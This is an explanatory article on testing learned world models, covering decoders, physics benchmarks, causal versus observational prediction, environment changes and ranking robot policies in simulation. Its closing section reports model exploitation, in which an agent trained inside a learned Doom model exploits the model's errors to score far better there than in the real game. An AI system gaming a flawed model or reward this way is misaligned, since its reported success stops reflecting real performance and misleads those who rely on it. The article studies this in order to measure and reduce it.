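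Dreamer 4 also had visible faults. Items in the player's inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time. The model has no access to anything it generated more than 9.6 seconds earlier. Hafner and colleagues say the model is far from a full clone of the game.

Completing 14 of 16 tasks is strong evidence that the model handles many of Minecraft's basic interactions, and its lead over Oasis is too large to be luck. But the researchers chose the tasks themselves and do not mention hiding the model's identity from the player. Even if the tasks were a random sample, 14 successes would be consistent with a true success rate from about 62% to 98%. A stricter test would use several players who do not know which model they are playing in, and include the real game as a control.

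Human play, like replanning, can also hide prediction errors, because a person who sees a block land in the wrong place can correct for it and still finish the wall. Success on short tasks is also weak evidence of accuracy on long ones. The agent trained inside Dreamer 4's model obtained a diamond in only 0.7% of its hour-long episodes in the real game. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to get one, which is far longer than the model's memory.

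Hafner and colleagues also trained the model on video of a real robot arm and had people control the imagined arm. The images show it picking up objects, flipping a bowl and moving a towel. They report no success counts for this experiment, so it is weaker evidence than the Minecraft test.

### What the decoder can hide or add

A viewer sees a latent only through the decoder, so a missing ball could come from an error in the encoder, the dynamics model or the decoder. The reconstructions in step 3 help narrow down the source.

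| Ball in the reconstruction | Ball in the decoded rollout | Likely source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | No fault of this kind |
| Visible | Missing | The latent dynamics |
| Missing | Missing | The encoder or the decoder |

If the ball is missing from both but a probe can recover its position from the encoded latent, the decoder has failed to draw the ball.

Even when the ball is missing only from the rollout, the dynamics may not be the only cause. DreamerV3's decoder trains on posteriors but decodes priors in a rollout, and it may decode them badly because they differ from the states it was trained on. DIAMOND generates images directly, so the paddle missing from its images is an error in its prediction.

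A decoder can also make a poor latent look good. In Pong, the opponent's paddle is usually close to the height of the ball. A decoder that has learned this could draw the paddle in a sensible place even if the latent contained only the ball. The picture would look right until the paddle was far from the ball's height.

Dreamer 4 has features that could have a similar effect. Its encoder and decoder learn to reconstruct images when up to 90% of the patches are missing, and the decoder can draw on earlier latents as well as the current one. Hafner and colleagues found that training on incomplete images made the generated videos more consistent. But because the decoder can fill gaps, a clean frame is weaker evidence that the current latent contains everything the frame shows.

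TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel have no decoder, so a tester has to freeze the model and train one on encoded latents paired with real images. Before applying the decoder to predicted latents, the tester should check it on held-out episodes, because a large decoder could memorise the training scenes and reproduce an image perfectly from a latent that only identified the episode and time step. If the held-out reconstructions are poor, the tester can't conclude much from poor pictures of a rollout.

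### What a frame cannot show

A single image does not show some parts of the true state, such as velocity. Suppose a cart-pole model predicts the pole's angle correctly but overestimates its angular velocity by 10 degrees per second. At 50 steps per second, the pole moves only 0.2 degrees too far in the next frame, which nobody would notice. If the pole is falling, the error grows to at least 5 degrees after half a second, because gravity adds to it. A viewer who watched only the first few frames would miss the problem and judge the model accurate.

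Longer rollouts help a viewer check velocity, because it soon affects what is visible. They do not help with something that becomes visible only after a particular action, such as the contents of a closed chest in Minecraft, unless the rollout includes that action.

### Realistic video and correct physics

People may also trust a rollout more because it looks realistic. The best evidence on whether they should comes from large video generators, which make much more realistic images than most latent world models. *WorldModelBench*, for example, compares two high-quality videos of a robot arm, one of which breaks the law of gravity by leaving the arm hanging in the air.

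In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested eight versions of six video models on the Physics-IQ benchmark. They filmed 66 physical experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. Each model received either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of that clip, and had to generate the next five seconds. All but one also received a text description of the scene.

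The score mainly compares where and when things move. For each video, the researchers mark the pixels that change, then divide the area where the real and generated motion overlap by the total area that either covers. If each motion covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the result is 50/150, or 0.33. The score also depends on how much movement occurs in each place and on the error in pixel values.

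Motamed and colleagues filmed every experiment twice under the same conditions to allow for chance. The two real videos overlapped by only 0.678 on average, so the researchers set the agreement between real videos as a score of 100. In any environment with some randomness, testers of latent world models could likewise run the same actions twice and use the difference between the results as a reference.

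The best model, a version of VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, although its videos looked the most real. Another AI model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged realism by trying to pick out the generated video from pairs of real and generated ones. It was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and at least 74.8% for every other model.

Across the eight models, the correlation between realism and the physics score was −0.46, which was not statistically significant. With so few models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.7 to be significant, so the study cannot rule out a moderate link in either direction. It does show that a model can produce very realistic video and still predict badly. In one scene, a burning match is lowered into a glass of water. In Runway Gen 3's version, each frame looked good, but a candle appeared and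 the match lit it, which was an impossible sequence.

Sora's low score partly reflects camera cuts rather than errors in physics. It often cut to a new angle despite instructions to keep the camera still, and the score penalises that heavily. The score can also be too generous. Stable Video Diffusion often produced objects from nowhere, but its score for where motion occurred was about as good as those of several other models. Gemini's explanations for its judgements often had nothing to do with the video.

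Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) later audited the benchmark in *Physics-IQ Verified*. They found unclear prompts for 34.8% of the videos. One prompt described a ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck but didn't give its speed. In 29.8% of the videos, the score counted movement unrelated to the experiment. After correcting both problems and changing the scoring, they tested six newer models. Four of the 15 pairs of models changed order, and Wan 2.2 dropped from first to third.

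Ranking world models by how their output looks can be misleading, since part of the original ranking reflected the wording of the prompts and stray movement. The audit also found that Sora 2 did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so testers who use a hosted model should record the date of the test.

Video models still had clear weaknesses in late 2026. 智东西's *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026) reports that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published a ranking of 16 video-generating world models on 24 November, based on 1,113 test items covering 14 abilities. Kling 4.0 came first with 53.32 points. Closed models averaged 48.7 and open ones 30.3, and the best open model, MiniMax H3, came eighth. The academy listed physical laws, cause and effect, and spatial reasoning among the models' remaining weaknesses. In October, 机器之心's *Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考！直面「物理规律理解」，最高仅57分* (2026)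 had reported a top score of 57 on a separate test of physical laws.

These scores are not comparable with the 29.5 on Physics-IQ because the tests and scales differ. The academy's total of 53.32 also combines many abilities, so it does not measure physical accuracy alone. According to 北京商报's *物理AI有了新考场* (2026), the academy's director, Wang Zhongyuan, complained in June that many existing tests focus on video generation, which he said does not represent the core ability of a world model. The academy's new ranking still consists mainly of video generators.

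## Changing the actions and the environment

A model can predict recorded futures well and still be wrong about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In a recording, each action came from a policy reacting to the situation, so a model can often predict what happens next from the situation alone. But a planner has to compare actions that nobody took. The first condition for a faithful model covers every action in every state, while an open-loop test on recorded behaviour checks only the actions that occurred.

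### What usually follows and what an action causes

There are two distributions that a model could learn:

observational: P(xₜ₊₁ | history, aₜ = a)

interventional: P(xₜ₊₁ | history, do(aₜ = a))

The observational distribution describes what followed in the recordings when the policy chose action a, while the interventional distribution describes what would follow if someone set the action to a regardless of the policy's choice. The notation do(·) comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality.

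Suppose two models train on 1,000 recordings of one driver approaching a traffic light. The driver brakes at every red light and never at a green one, and the car stops exactly when she brakes. One model has learned that braking stops the car, while the other has learned that cars stop at red lights and ignores the brake.

| Light and action | Recordings | True result | Model that uses the brake | Model that uses the light |
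|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, brakes | 500 | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Green, does not brake | 500 | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |
| Red, does not brake | 0 | Drives on | Drives on | Stops |
| Green, brakes | 0 | Stops | Stops | Drives on |

Both models have zero error on these recordings and on any new recordings of the same careful driver. The observational distribution for "red, does not brake" is undefined because that case never occurs in the recordings. The interventional distribution is still clear, since a car that is made not to brake drives on. A planner that used the model based on the light would have no reason to brake at a red light, because that model predicts the car will stop anyway.

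If the driver missed five of the 500 red lights, that model would be wrong about five recordings, an average error of 0.5% that a tester could easily overlook. If a coin toss on a test track decided whether to brake in 100 of the 1,000 approaches, about 50 recordings would contradict the model.

The two distributions can also differ when every action appears in the data, if something the model cannot observe affects both the action and the result. Suppose the road is icy half the time and only the driver can tell. She brakes gently on ice, stopping in 60 metres, and hard on a dry road, stopping in 20. Gentle braking on a dry road would take 30 metres, but she never does it, so gentle braking always takes 60 metres in the recordings. If someone told her to brake gently every time, her stopping distance would average 45 metres.

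If the latent holds the full state, including the ice, and the recordings contain every action in every state, the two distributions are the same.

### Replacing the recorded actions

A quick test of whether a world model ignores actions needs only recordings. The tester runs the model twice from the same recorded starting observations, first with the recorded action and then with a different one, and measures each prediction's error against the recorded future. That future resulted from the recorded action, so a model that uses actions should do worse with the different one. If the model ignores the action, the ratio of the second error to the first is about 1.

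Han and colleagues ran this test on the block-pushing robot arm, using the same predicted rewards whose error grew with the horizon. They replaced each executed action with another that the planner drew independently from the same state. The one-step error rose by only about 9%. They conclude that the dynamics depend modestly on the action.

A rise of 9% is hard to interpret, because the recordings do not show how much the true result would have changed. Both actions came from the same planner, so they may have been similar. The robot acts about ten times a second, so a single action has little time to have an effect, and small arm movements may hardly affect the reward when the arm is not touching the block. In Gymnasium's cart-pole, a push changes the velocities at once but the positions only from the following step, so comparing only the next positions would give a ratio of 1 even for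 a perfect model.

Longer rollouts give actions more time to affect the outcome. Han and colleagues also swapped in actions from other moments of the same episode, and the error rose more at longer horizons. However, they warn that only their one-step test comes close to a causal test. The robot reacts to what it sees, so its later actions contain information about later states.

The driver example shows how this can mislead. Suppose the car is waiting at a red light and the driver pulls away after 20 seconds, when the light turns green. A model could use the recorded actions to predict when the light turns green. Shuffling the actions would then raise the model's error, even though the accelerator has no effect on the light. A planner using that model might press the accelerator to turn the light green.

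Even a clean one-step test shows only that the model's prediction depends on the action. A model could wrongly predict that a car will roll backwards if its driver does not brake at a red light. Its error would still rise when the tester removed the braking action from the input, because the car in the recording stopped. To check the model's prediction for a different action, the tester needs the true result of that action.

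### Branching from one state

A simulator can supply that result, because a tester can return it to the same state as often as necessary.

1. Run the simulator to a chosen state and save it, including the state of its random-number generator.
2. Run several action sequences from there, restoring the saved state before each. Include the recorded actions, random ones, some that the planner proposes and, where possible, no action.
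3. Give the model the observations that led up to the saved state, and roll it forward under each sequence.
4. Compare each predicted branch with the simulator's, and compare the differences between branches too.
5. Repeat from many states, including some where objects are about to touch.

Comparing the outcomes of different actions can reveal model errors that don't show up in the average error. Suppose a robot can push a block left, push it right or leave it alone, and two models predict where the block will end up.

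| Action | Simulator | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push left | −4 cm | 0 cm | −1 cm |
| Leave alone | 0 cm | 0 cm | +3 cm |
| Push right | +4 cm | 0 cm | +7 cm |

Model A has the smaller average error, 2.7 cm against 3 cm, but its predictions don't depend on the pushes. Model B always places the block 3 cm too far to the right but predicts the effect of each push exactly. The relative error that Francisco and colleagues used for altered latents can also be applied to the difference between pushing left and pushing right, where it is 1 for model A and 0 for model B. Model B is much better for choosing a direction, though it could miss a target by 3 cm, so both kinds of error are worth reporting.

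The tester fixes every action sequence in advance, so later actions carry no information about what the simulator will do next, and the test still measures the causal effects of the actions over long horizons. In a random environment, restoring the random-number generator's state for each branch helps ensure that differences between branches come from the actions. The tester can also run each branch many times and compare the distributions of outcomes.

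A tester can't return a real robot and its block to exactly the same state, but can let a random-number generator choose some of the actions, within safe limits, and score the model separately on those steps. Because these actions are random, no hidden cause can have influenced them.

Han and colleagues provide some informal evidence of this kind from a simulated version of their task, in which the model received the true state. They decoded the robot's candidate plans at three moments into pictures, and the predicted block correctly stayed still until the arm made contact. But the pictures cover only a few plans and do not show how far the block would really have moved under each one.

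### Changing colours, shapes and physics

A tester can also keep the actions the same and change the environment. Maes and colleagues designed stable-worldmodel, an open platform presented in May 2026, partly for this purpose. In the environments it fully supports, a tester can change appearance (such as colour and lighting), geometry (such as size and shape) or physics (such as mass, friction and gravity). These settings stay fixed throughout each episode, so a failure reflects a lasting change rather than random flicker. The platform cannot edit the internal rules of Atari games, so it changes only their images.

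The main case study uses Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target outline. It compares LeWorldModel with two other latent world models, PLDM and DINO-WM. Like LeWorldModel, PLDM learns its encoder and dynamics together without rewards, while DINO-WM adds learned dynamics to a frozen, pretrained image encoder. All three were trained on expert demonstrations.

When the starts and goals came from expert trajectories, LeWorldModel succeeded in 94% of episodes, DINO-WM in 92% and PLDM in 78%. When they came from a random policy's trajectories, the rates fell to 50.8%, 20.0% and 50.8%, although the environment had not changed. The table shows the results of then changing one property at a time.

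| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Block colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Agent size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Agent shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Block shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |

LeWorldModel's success rate stayed high on near-white and green backgrounds but collapsed on strong reds, blues and purples. The background's colour has no effect on how the block moves, and the model's dynamics supported successful plans about half the time in the original colours, so the additional failures probably began in the encoder, which gave the dynamics unfamiliar latents. The target outline is green, and Maes and colleagues suspect that the model relied on particular colour contrasts.

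Changes in size and shape are harder to interpret because they also change the true result of a push. For example, a larger agent touches the block sooner, and a model trained with only one size has no examples of this.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. All the scores after a change are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 episodes per test. A score of 20% from 50 episodes is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 33%.

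The choice of baseline matters even more. The February 2026 version of *stable-worldmodel-v1* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) listed the same DINO-WM scores beside a baseline of 94%, which came from expert trajectories. The score of 18% after recolouring the agent looks like a severe drop from 94%, but it is only two points below the matched baseline of 20% in the May version. A fair baseline uses the unchanged environment with the same planner and the same kinds of starts and goals.

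Maes and colleagues also compared the prediction errors of successful and failed plans, using 256 trajectories at each of four levels of change. Errors tended to rise as conditions moved further from the training data. But at every level, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so a model's prediction error was a poor guide to whether a plan would succeed.

The platform can change mass, friction and gravity, but the paper reports no results for those changes. Its results therefore show a lot about how fragile the encoders are but much less about whether the models have learned physical laws.

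### Isolating single physical rules

Many rules operate at once in a complex game such as Minecraft, so it is hard to tell which one a wrong prediction violates. Li and colleagues therefore built SmallWorlds (published in November 2025) around ten simple physical scenes, such as free fall, a pendulum, a rolling object and an elastic collision. The actions are forces or torques on the main object, and the models receive the full state but no reward. In a separate geometry task, the models predict where marked points will appear in the image as the camera moves.

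This design removes much of the gap between observational and interventional prediction. The data come from random episodes, so the actions were not chosen by a trained policy reacting to the scene. Because the full state is available, there are also no hidden causes. A low error is therefore good evidence that a model predicts the effects of actions, at least within the range of its training data.

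The researchers compared DreamerV3's recurrent dynamics, an IRIS-style transformer, MoSim, and Diffusion Forcing, which predicts sequences by removing noise from them. The table gives the mean squared error over 90 predicted steps. Only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Model | Spinning | Rolling | Circular motion | Rotation | Marked points | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3's dynamics | 341.6 | 0.026 | 0.823 | 0.084 | 4.67 | 1,094.9 |
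| Transformer | 64.1 | 0.014 | 0.978 | 0.023 | 1.67 | 545.7 |
| MoSim | 0.63 | 0.0035 | 0.0012 | 0.0000001 | 0.09 | 2,683.9 |
| Diffusion Forcing | 2.32 | 0.0018 | 0.018 | 0.0012 | 0.15 | 332.8 |

MoSim was the most accurate on three of the four physical scenes and on the marked points. It predicts how fast the state is changing, which Li and colleagues think suits smooth physical motion better than the abrupt changes in Atari games. The researchers also gave MoSim an advantage by specifying which of its inputs were positions and which were velocities. Diffusion Forcing was less precise on most physical scenes but more consistent across different kinds of environment.

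DreamerV3's dynamics had the largest error in four of the six columns. The input contained the full state, as in the scrambled cart-pole experiment, so the error must come from the model's design or training.

A model can have a low error on one of these scenes without having learned the rule behind it. For example, it might predict falling balls accurately at the speeds in its training data and fail at higher speeds. The benchmark lets testers control the range of initial velocities, so they could train a model on slow balls and test it on fast ones, but the main comparison does not include such a test.

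A tester could also check directly whether the model's predictions obey a known physical rule. For example, an elastic collision should conserve total energy when no outside force acts, and the tester can calculate the energy from the predicted positions and velocities. If the predictions lose 10% of the energy in every collision, the model has learned the wrong rule, even if its squared error is small.

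### Exploring first and answering questions later

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader test called WorldTest. An agent first explores an environment freely, with no reward and unlimited restarts. It is then scored on a challenge in a related but altered environment. The score depends only on the agent's behaviour, so the same test works for a person, a language model or an agent with a latent world model.

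AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of things like plant growth. Seventeen of the worlds involve chance. The agent can press arrow keys, click on squares or wait. Each world has three tests, making 129 tasks in total.

- In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches an episode with part of the grid hidden and chooses which of six options shows the hidden part at the end.
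- In change detection, one of the world's rules changes partway through, and the agent has to report when.
- In planning, the agent has to produce a target arrangement without restarting.

Before exploring, the agent learns which type of test is coming but not its details. Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models, and added Claude Opus 4.6 in a later revision.

| Model | Masked frames | Change detection | Planning | Overall |
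|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% | 39.9% |
| o3 | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% | 27.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% | 15.7% |

Guessing would score about 17% on masked frames, so the weakest models barely beat chance there. The human baseline of 90.2% overall is generous because it uses the 80th percentile of scores from the 20 people who tried each problem. A problem marked only right or wrong therefore counts as solved if about five of the 20 solved it. Each model had a single attempt. The true gap between a typical person and Claude Opus 4.6 must be smaller than the reported gap, and developers have since released stronger models.

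An agent can score low on AutumnBench even when it has the right dynamics. Warrier and colleagues tested an agent with access to the true program behind each world, and it still scored below the human baseline on all three types of test. Like a return, the score depends on the whole agent, including how well it plans and interprets what it sees. A tester using this procedure on a latent world model should also run the same planner with the true simulator, to see how much of the failure comes from the model.

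### Whether the data could have revealed the rule

An agent may also fail because it never saw the relevant rule in action. The AutumnBench worlds are written as programs, so Warrier and colleagues could measure what share of each world's conditional rules a person or model triggered at least once while exploring. People triggered 92.5% on average, and the original five models averaged between 69.3% and 82.5%. Each model tended to score higher in worlds where it had triggered more of the rules, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.40. Poor exploration therefore seems to explain some of the failures, but probably not most of them.

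People also waited and restarted much more than the models did. Each made up about 12.5% of people's distinct actions, while the two together made up less than 7% for every model. Waiting shows what happens without intervention. In one run, Claude 4 Sonnet concluded that the left arrow moved a blue square to the right and that the other three arrows moved it to the left. During the test, the square moved with no key pressed. Waiting for several steps during exploration would probably have revealed this.

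To interpret a model's failure after a change, a tester can check whether two different sets of rules would both fit the training data but give different results in the new conditions. If so, the training data alone were not enough to determine which set was right.

| Change | Training data | Could the data reveal the result? | Likely meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No braking at a red light | The driver always brakes at red | No | The data lack the necessary case |
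| No braking at a red light | Many random decisions to brake | Yes | The model or its training is at fault |
| Gravity is halved | One strength of gravity | No | The model has no basis for the new prediction |
| Gravity is halved | Many strengths, with time to watch objects fall | Yes | The model does not infer gravity from what it sees |
| The background turns red | White backgrounds only | No | The encoder depends on the background colour |

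Recordings with only white backgrounds cannot prove that a background's colour has no effect on how a block slides, although people take this for granted. To handle a red background, a model needs either training data with varied backgrounds or a built-in assumption that the colour doesn't matter.

Maes and colleagues similarly point out that some physical interactions, such as contact between objects, may occur only under particular behaviour, so a dataset can lack them entirely. A model trained on data without contact could do well on a standard benchmark and still have no sound basis for predicting what happens when objects touch.

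If the cause of a failure is unclear, a tester can retrain the same model on data that include the missing cases and test it again on new examples. If the error disappears, the original data were probably the cause, and the remedy is to collect more varied data. If the error remains, more data of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the developers need to change the model's inputs, design or training objective. Until one of these remedies works, the model is unsuitable for planning in those conditions, even if it could not have learned the rule from its training data.

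## Scoring the model by the decisions made with it

Someone planning with a world model may care more about whether it leads to good decisions than about its individual predictions. Task reward also reflects decisions, but an agent trained together with its model may have learned to avoid situations where the model is wrong. A stricter test fixes the policy, or the rule for choosing between plans, before the model is introduced, so that it cannot adapt to the model's errors. The score comes from the real environment.

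### Acting on the model's frames

The AI company Reka introduced the benchmark *WorldModelGym* in June 2026. The benchmark originally tested how well a policy performs when it receives only the model's predictions. It runs a frozen policy twice in the real environment.

1. In the direct run, the policy receives real frames. Its average return is R₁.
2. In the coupled run, the policy receives frames from the model. Each action goes to both the model and the real environment, and only the real rewards count. The average return is R₂.

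The score is R₂/R₁, the share of the return that the policy retains. If a cart-pole policy lasts 500 steps with real frames and 350 with the model's, its retention is 0.7. The drop might occur because the model's pole falls more slowly than the real one, so the policy pushes too late.

To allow for random environments, the benchmark lets the model correct its state at fixed intervals using the real observations so far. The policy still acts only on predicted frames.

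Reka supplies the policies and requires them to be competent, because a random policy earns the same return whatever it observes. This version of the test covered 125 tasks, including 49 Atari games and 50 robot tasks from the Meta-World collection. The test needs only one model prediction per real step, whereas Reka estimates that a sampling-based planner evaluates about 10,000 candidate rollouts per step.

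Retention can overstate a model's accuracy, because a model could be wrong about every action the policy avoids and still score 1. Frequent corrections also make the test easier. When the environment changes slowly, a model that just repeats the last real frame might retain much of the return, so a persistence baseline would help here too.

The score can also be too harsh. A policy trained on sharp images might fail on slightly blurred ones even if the model put every object in the right place. The test can't be run on models without a decoder, such as TD-MPC2, unless someone adds one.

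### Choosing between five plans

By July 2026, Reka's *WorldModelGym* had a different design. The model receives eight frames of history and five prepared action sequences, of which four are similar to each other and one is random. Reka has already run all five from the same state in the real environment. The model predicts the total reward for each sequence, and the benchmark picks the one with the highest prediction. The score compares the real returns:

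normalised regret = (best − chosen) / (best − random)

In Reka's published example, a robot arm has to reach a button and press it. The best of the four prepared sequences does both, while the other three get near the button but barely press it.

| Sequence | Real return | Regret if chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 620 | 0 |
| Second | 272 | 0.59 |
| Third | 265 | 0.60 |
| Fourth | 211 | 0.70 |
| Random | 33 | 1 |

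If the model chooses the second sequence, its regret is (620 − 272) / (620 − 33) = 0.59. A regret of 1 is the score for choosing the random sequence. Reka describes that score as no better than random, but choosing one of these five sequences at random would give an average regret of 0.58. A model that chose the second-best sequence would therefore do slightly worse than random choice, even though its regret is well below 1.

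Regret depends only on which sequence has the highest predicted return. A model could overestimate every return by 500 points and still have a regret of 0. A model that guesses at random will also pick the best of five sequences 20% of the time. Reka therefore also reports the normalised difference between predicted and actual rewards.

This version suits a different set of models, those that predict reward. TD-MPC2 already does, while LeWorldModel would need an added reward head, and errors in that head would worsen the model's score.

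Reka acknowledges that the test, because it is open-loop, does not capture how an agent would behave over a long closed-loop run. Five sequences are also far fewer than a planner would compare. Reka opened a leaderboard for this version on 28 July 2026, but neither of its two announcements gives scores for any model, so we can't tell from them whether either design distinguishes good models from bad ones in practice.

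### Ranking whole policies

Researchers can also use a world model to compare complete policies before trying them on a robot. To check whether the comparison is reliable, they run several policies in closed loop inside the model, run the same policies in reality, and compare the success rates.

The usual summary is the Pearson correlation, which measures how close the pairs of success rates lie to a straight line. One very poor policy can make it misleadingly high, as in this invented example.

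| Policy | Success in reality | Success in the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 5% |
| B | 80% | 78% |
| C | 84% | 70% |
| D | 88% | 62% |

The Pearson correlation is 0.96, even though the model ranks the three good policies in reverse order. Without policy A, the correlation is −1. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the order, is only 0.2, and the model ranks only half of the six pairs correctly.

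Robotics researchers also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which weights each ranking mistake by the difference in real success between the policies. For each policy, the tester finds all the policies that the model ranks on the wrong side of it and takes the largest difference in real success. The MMRV is the average of these differences, which here is (0 + 8 + 4 + 8) / 4 = 5 percentage points, or 0.05. It is low because the good policies have nearly equal success rates. Someone who trusted the model would deploy B and lose only 8 percentage points of success. Yu and colleagues give a formula with the same name that uses positions in the ranking instead of success rates, so the two versions are not comparable.

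Published tests often compare policies of very unequal quality. *RoboScape* (2025) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.953 between success in its world model and in a simulator, using versions of a single policy saved every 250 epochs until training converged. Early versions usually fail and late ones usually succeed, so this result may show only that the model separates trained policies from untrained ones. In Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation*, human judges watching the output of the company's world model identified the best and worst of eight policies but put some similar ones in the wrong order.

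The best test includes several policies of similar quality, each run in enough real trials to rank them. If two policies succeed 80% and 84% of the time, 100 trials of each are too few to tell them apart reliably.

### What robot studies have found

WorldGym is a video world model for testing robot policies. It starts from one real image, generates the results of a policy's actions, and uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot completed its task. Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues report in *WorldGym* that success in the model correlates strongly with success on real robots and that the model preserves the ranking of policies. A Papernotes summary of the paper gives the Pearson correlation as 0.78.

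In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) used WorldGym's procedure to compare several new world models. They ran three robot policies (OpenVLA, Octo and RT-1-X) on 17 tasks, with 30 rollouts per task and policy. The table shows results for two of the world models. One uses latents trained only to reconstruct images. The other uses latents that were also trained to be easy to predict, and its decoder receives an earlier frame. Both generate images by removing noise in either ten steps or two.

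| Latents | Noise-removal steps | OpenVLA | Octo | RT-1-X | All three policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 10 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Reconstruction only | 2 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Predictable | 10 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Predictable | 2 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The single-policy columns show whether the model predicts which tasks are difficult for each policy. The last column combines all 51 policy-task pairs, so it also reflects differences between policies. With ten steps, the predictable model's combined correlation was 0.62, although it could hardly predict which tasks RT-1-X would complete.

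The reconstruction model's combined score fell from 0.51 to 0.21 with fewer steps, while its scores for single policies barely changed. With two steps, it wrongly ranked Octo above OpenVLA. A combined correlation can therefore change sharply depending on whether the model ranks a few policies correctly, even if its predictions for individual tasks are no better or worse.

These results come from one training run per world model, and the standard errors for single policies are mostly around 0.2. The predictable model's advantage in the last column was statistically significant with two steps but not with ten (p = 0.076).

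The judge also introduces errors. Scardecchia and Yang tested theirs, Claude Opus 5.5, on 48 videos of real robots. It labelled all 24 successes correctly but counted six of the 24 failures as successes. If it made mistakes at the same rate on generated videos, a policy with a true success rate of 20% would appear to succeed 40% of the time, and one with a true rate of 80% would appear to succeed 85% of the time. The better policy would still rank higher, but the difference would shrink from 60 percentage points to 45.

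In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues on Google DeepMind's robotics team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to respond to a robot's planned movements. They ran eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy in it on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged the eight-second videos. The researchers report that the model ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials.

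They then tested the strongest policy after changing the background, adding small or large distracting objects, or giving the robot an unfamiliar object to handle. Predicted and real success had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. These figures compare conditions for one policy, so they aren't evidence about ranking different policies. With only four kinds of change, a correlation of 0.86 could easily be due to chance. When the researchers compared five policies on unfamiliar objects, all five did badly, which made them hard to rank.

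The team also used the model to look for unsafe behaviour by the robot. In one generated scene, the robot reached for a block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. Both behaviours also occurred when the team recreated the scenes with real props. The model can therefore reveal real dangers, but these tests don't show how many it misses.

*Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reported a stronger result from a larger comparison. It tested eight general-purpose robot policies in 4,188 rollouts and compared the results with a leaderboard based on real robots. The Pearson correlation was 0.989 and the Spearman correlation was 0.970. Swapping two neighbouring policies in an otherwise correct ranking would give a Spearman correlation of 0.976, so the model must have put nearly all of them in the right order.

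### Why a good ranking may not extend to new policies

A model can rank policies well and still be wrong about how often they succeed. Veo's estimates of success rates were too low, while both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks too easy. An error that is about the same for every policy does not affect the ranking. The error matters much more if it depends on how familiar the policy is.

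*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that an early version of WorldGym tended to underestimate policies whose behaviour was in its training data and overestimate those with unfamiliar behaviour. It still ranked the tested policies correctly. But the same bias could lead to the wrong choice if, for example, a familiar policy succeeds 70% of the time and an unfamiliar one 60%, while the model's estimates are 65% and 75%.

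One possible cause is that a world model can show a robot succeeding when the real attempt would fail. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* calls this "self-correcting". For example, a gripper might close just beside a cup, and the model might then show the cup rising with the gripper because that usually happened in the training videos.

The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that agreement depends on which policies researchers test. A simulator that ranks familiar policies correctly may misrank one that visits new states or benefits from an error in the model.

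### Model exploitation

Model exploitation occurs when a planner or policy uses a model's errors to score well inside it. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early case. The agent played a version of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of steps the player survives. The agent trained entirely inside a learned model of the game and found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing.

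In one setting, the agent survived for 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 steps of a random policy. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the model's predictions more random, so its errors were harder to exploit. With a suitable amount of randomness, the agent survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game.

Yu and colleagues propose a simple measure of this problem:

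exploitation gap = predicted return − real return

Both returns are measured after the policy is optimised inside the model. In the Doom example, the gap was 1,893 steps in the first setting and −174 in the second, where the model was harder than the real game.

Search can produce a large gap between the chosen plan's estimated value and its true value, even if the model's errors average zero. Suppose every available plan has a true value of 50 points, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. A planner that picks the plan with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high.

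| Plans compared | Average estimate for the chosen plan | Real value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 50 | 12 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 89 | 50 | 39 |

Similar plans usually have similar errors, so a real planner's gap might grow more slowly. But the example shows why a model can do well on five prepared sequences and still mislead a planner that searches thousands.

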